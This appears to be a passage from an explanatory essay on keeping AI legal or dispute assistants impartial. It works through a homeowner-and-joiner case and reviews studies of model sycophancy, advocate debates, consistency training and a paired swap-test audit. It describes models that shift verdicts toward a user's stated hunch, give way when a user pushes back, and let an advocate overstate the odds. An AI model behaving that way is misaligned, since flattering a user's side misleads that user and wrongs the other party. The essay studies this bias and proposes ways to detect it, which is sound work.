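A two-step assistant would handle her case like this:

1. A fact-finder, which is a fresh copy of the model that doesn't know who is asking, reads the file and writes a record of the disputed facts, the evidence on each side and a probability for each fact.
2. Ordinary software saves the record so that no later step can edit it.
3. An advocate, a copy of the model that works for Maya, reads the record and writes her letter and her advice.
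4. The advocate lists for Maya every place where the letter departs from the record, and the software prints the record's own figures beside the list.

| Question | Main evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Did Maya change the worktop? | His account of the call, her email, no signed order | 60% |
| If she did, did the change cause the delay? | Supplier's delivery dates, his other job | 50% |
| Does he owe her £4,000? | 1 − 0.60 × 0.50 | 70% |

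The letter can leave out Maya's email and state flatly that the other job caused the delay. The list shows Maya the email and an estimate, based on the record, of only a 70% chance that something other than her change was to blame. If a hearing would cost her £300, she should accept any offer above £2,500 based on that estimate, whereas an advocate free to raise the estimate to 85% could lead her to turn down £2,800. If the joiner used the same system with the same file, his letter would be quite different, but he would see the same 70% estimate.

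### How the separation can fail

A neutral fact-finder can still be misled by a slanted record. If Maya uploads the contract and the delivery note but not her email, it will overrate her case. Organizing a one-sided account can even strengthen its effect. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, had models decide criminal cases from descriptions that largely follow the prosecution's story. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B became more likely to accept that story when it first sorted the facts under headings (who acted, against whom, what they did and with what state of mind). It convicted 56% of the innocent defendants, up from 30%, but it also acquitted only 22% of the guilty, down from 70%, so it was right more often overall.

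The fact-finder may also infer which side it serves. Cho and colleagues warn that a model with a long history of conversations can infer a user's role even if nobody states it, so the fact-finder should start without that history. An outsider's view does not guarantee accuracy either. In Chen and colleagues' Reddit experiment, it only reversed the direction of Gemini's mistakes.

The advocate may distort the record by describing a 70% chance as "a very strong case". Self-blinding showed that models overruled a blind verdict more often when it went against the user. Software, not the advocate, should therefore print the figures. If Maya finds new evidence, such as a signed drawing, the fact-finder should start again with that evidence added to the file.

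If both steps use the same model, they may also share its mistakes. If the fact-finder misreads "settled the worktop" as an admission, the advocate will probably read it the same way and see nothing to disclose. A second copy that only checks the reasoning may not help. On another set of cases, Jeong and Lee's system convicted 39% of innocent defendants without a reviewer and 56% with a general critic running on the same model. A model from another company would help only where it makes different mistakes.

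The experiments below test parts of this design, or cheaper substitutes for it.

### Telling the model to be neutral

A reminder to be neutral made no clear difference to Spamann's law students, and similar instructions are unreliable with models. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, added a user's hunch, such as "It is probably not the case", to debate questions with no agreed answer. They compared how often a model said yes when the hunch pointed each way:

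score = log₁₀(share of "yes" when nudged toward yes ÷ share of "yes" when nudged toward no)

A model that says yes 80% of the time in one condition and 40% in the other scores 0.30. A score of zero means the hunch made no difference, and a negative score means the model leaned against the user. Without any safeguard, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 4B averaged about 0.65, so they said yes more than four times as often when the user hinted at that answer.

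Bhalla and Gligorić then told the models not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the user's hunch less, but still did so to some extent. Llama followed it more than before, while Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned against the user, leaned further. The instruction also helped least when it was most needed, which was when the user sounded most certain.

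An instruction that does reduce sycophancy may also make the model less likely to accept reliable information. Shapira and colleagues repeated their comparison of suggestions from the user and from a reliable source, with prompts against sycophancy added. The more a prompt reduced agreement with the user, the more it reduced agreement with the reliable source (a correlation of 0.87 for the four leading models). For Maya, such an instruction might stop the assistant from simply accepting her account of the phone call, but it might also make it give less weight to the supplier's delivery dates.

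### Making the case for the other side first

Asking for the opposing case gives the model a specific task. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, traced several biases to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. If they are right, a person needs to think through the other possibility, and resolving to be fair is not enough.

The evidence from people is mostly encouraging. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the influence of a first number on later estimates, and found that experts who listed arguments against the number were less swayed by it. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff found that listing the weaknesses of their own case helped mock litigants settle. However, a guest post on the legal blog Disputing describes a study of litigation goals in which considering a case's weaknesses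 did not make people's expectations more realistic. The exercise may work better for people who were assigned a side an hour ago than for people who have been involved in a case for months.

Bhalla and Gligorić built a version for models. They showed each model ten worked examples in which the reasoning identified what the user was suggesting, asked what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, and considered general knowledge before reaching an answer. When users sounded certain, four of the six models scored close to zero, between −0.09 and 0.06. Gemma still scored 0.37, which means it said yes more than twice as often when the user hinted at it. Claude Haiku scored −0.37, which means it said yes less than half as often when the user wanted a yes. It had scored −0.35 there with no safeguard, so the method mostly failed to correct an existing lean rather than causing one.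 In a separate check, Claude Sonnet still changed its answers in response to real evidence.

This comparison slightly favors the method. The models that got only the instruction had to reply with a single word, while the others could write out their reasoning and had ten examples to copy, so the gain might have come from the reasoning or the examples. Reasoning alone is an unlikely explanation, at least for small models. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested three models with about 7 billion weights each on questions where a user pushed a wrong answer. Telling them to think step by step changed their accuracy from 12% to 8%, from 18% to 12% and from 13% to 15%.

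In Maya's case, the fact-finder could write the strongest argument for each party before giving any probability. It wouldn't need to know which of them is asking.

### Giving each side an advocate

A developer could instead give the opposing case to a separate advocate and let a model acting as judge decide. Jeong and Lee tested half of this arrangement, with a defence lawyer but no prosecutor. One model plays both judge and lawyer. The judge asks in turn whether the act was an offence, whether anything justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible. For each question, the judge gives a provisional answer, the lawyer attacks it, and the judge decides again. An answer in the defendant's favour on any question ends the case.

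Their headline result is a fall in wrongful convictions from 83% to 17% on real South Korean cases, but the 83% belongs to a different system that other researchers had trained on artificial acquittals. Comparing the same models with and without the new system gives a more mixed picture:

| Real Korean cases | Innocent convicted, before → after | Guilty acquitted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 17% | 10% → 31% |
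| Gemma 2 9B | 90% → 30% | 1% → 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% → 46% | 45% → 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% → 58% | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% → 62% | not given |

Qwen and Gemma improved a lot, GPT-4.1 mini hardly changed, and Llama convicted more innocent people than before. The lawyer isn't responsible for all of the improvement, because the new system also changed how the judge worked through the stages. When Jeong and Lee removed only the lawyer, on a set of artificial acquittals, Qwen's wrongful convictions rose from 23% to 39%, but its wrongful acquittals fell from 22% to 2%. Averaged over the two kinds of defendant, Qwen made slightly fewer mistakes without the lawyer. Jeong and Lee accept that the lawyer acts as a counterweight and doesn't make the judge better at telling the guilty from the innocent.

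A counterweight makes sense in a criminal court, where convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. Between Maya and the joiner, a mistake against one is no worse than a mistake against the other, so a system with a lawyer for only one of them would be partial. The effect also depends on how strongly the lawyer argues. With a milder lawyer, Qwen convicted 59% of the innocent Korean defendants instead of 17%.

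Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much an advocate's skill matters when both sides have one. They took 15 appeals that had divided real judges in the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model judges (some of them the same model with more or less time to reason) decided between arguments by different advocates. On average, each advocate argued for both sides equally often, so equally skilled advocates should each have won about half the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to 90% of cases, depending on the judge.

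Some of an advocate's success is proper, since a better argument may contain better law. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against a copy of itself that had read the arguments from the real case. The copy won slightly more often in all eight match-ups, so legal content seems to explain only part of an advocate's success. If Maya's assistant runs on a stronger model than the joiner's, she may win for that reason.

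When the parties swapped order, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of cases, depending on the judge. Suttle and Lillis attribute most of this to order, but a judge that varies from run to run will sometimes change its verdict even when the order stays the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the lowest rate at 11%, gave its usual answer 92% of the time when it read no arguments. Two such runs would disagree in up to 15% of cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so inconsistency alone could explain its 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 18% of cases, and inconsistency would explain changes in at most 6%, so order did affect its verdicts.

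The same study gives a good reason to settle the facts before the user can reply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the facts with an argument against the side it had chosen, it changed its verdict in 11% of cases. When the same argument came as a user's reply to its verdict, it did so in 55%. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict slightly less often when the argument came as a reply. A judge that hears two advocates at once has no single user to defer to.

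A developer who wants opposing advocates should therefore use the same model for both, run the case in both orders, and treat a verdict that changes with the order as undecided.

### Training the model to answer alike

Unlike instructions and advocates, training changes the model itself. In consistency training, the model answers a question without seeing the user's opinion, then learns to give the same answer when the opinion is included. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that this made Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Google models less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, without lowering their scores on a broad test of academic knowledge. They also tried preference tuning, which shows the model its answers with and without the opinion and teaches it to prefer the one it gave without it. This worked very well on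 the smallest model but was the least effective method on Gemini.

The older form of consistency training has the model copy answers it wrote before training began. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) instead had the model write new answers throughout training, and scored each by how likely the original model would have been to write it if the user had given no opinion. Across three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, the share of answers that matched the user's wrong suggestion fell from 15.4% to 8.1% with the new method and to 11.2% with the older one. Some of those answers were mistakes the models would have made anyway, and the suggestion accounted for only 1 to 3 percentage points after training. The older method lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three tests of general ability by 15 to 35 points,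 while the new one kept them within about 7 points of the original.

The suggestions in both studies were always wrong, so a model could get a perfect score by ignoring its user. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models may have learned to ignore too much. Other kinds of training have caused this problem. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* describes a test in which a user hesitantly suggested the right answer to 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly. Models trained on examples of disagreeing with mistaken users accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections, while models that were just told to think step by step accepted 61% to 75%. The paper's own method, which rewards each step of reasoning that makes the model surer of the right answer, did better both at accepting good corrections (65% to 80%) and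 at resisting bad ones.

Developers could adapt consistency training to disputes by giving the model Maya's file twice, once from her and once from the joiner, and rewarding it for reaching the same probability both times. This training should apply only to the fact-finder, because the advocate needs to know whom it is advising.

### Auditing an assistant with paired cases

A developer can tell whether any safeguard works by running a swap test on many disputes. The test runs each dispute once with each party as the user, in new conversations with memory off. The claimant's account should come first in half the disputes, or each dispute should be run in both orders.

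Some pairs will produce different winners. In a "toward" flip, each party wins when he or she is the one asking, and in an "away" flip, each loses. Partiality is the share of pairs that flip toward the user minus the share that flip away. If 13% flip toward and 7% flip away, it is six points, about the size of the gap in the GPT-4o bets. The number of pairs an auditor needs depends on how many flip in total:

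pairs needed ≈ 7.85 × share of pairs that flip ÷ gap²

The 7.85 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a gap of 0.06:

| Share of pairs that flip | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 11% | about 240 |
| 20% | about 440 |
| 30% | about 650 |

These must be different disputes, because repeats of one say little about the next.

Asking for a probability instead of a winner takes fewer pairs. It also helps separate how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes how a count of changed answers mixes up the two. For example, a model that drops from 90% to 70% has moved a long way without changing its verdict. With probabilities, the formula uses the variance of the differences within pairs instead of the share of flips. If those differences have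 a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a six-point gap takes only 7.85 × 15² ÷ 6², or about 50 pairs.

An assistant would pass this audit if it always answered 50% or if it ignored everything its user told it. The auditor should therefore include disputes with known outcomes to check accuracy, and add a genuine new document to some runs to check that the estimate changes when it should.

Maya can't collect 240 disputes, but she can test the assistant on hers. She could paste the whole file into ten new conversations as the café owner and ten as the joiner, and ask each time for the chance that the joiner owes her the money. If the answers vary by about 5 percentage points from run to run, 20 conversations are barely enough to detect a six-point gap between the two sides' averages. If she finds a gap, her best estimate probably lies between the two averages, though she couldn't tell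 from this how the assistant would treat her in a different dispute.
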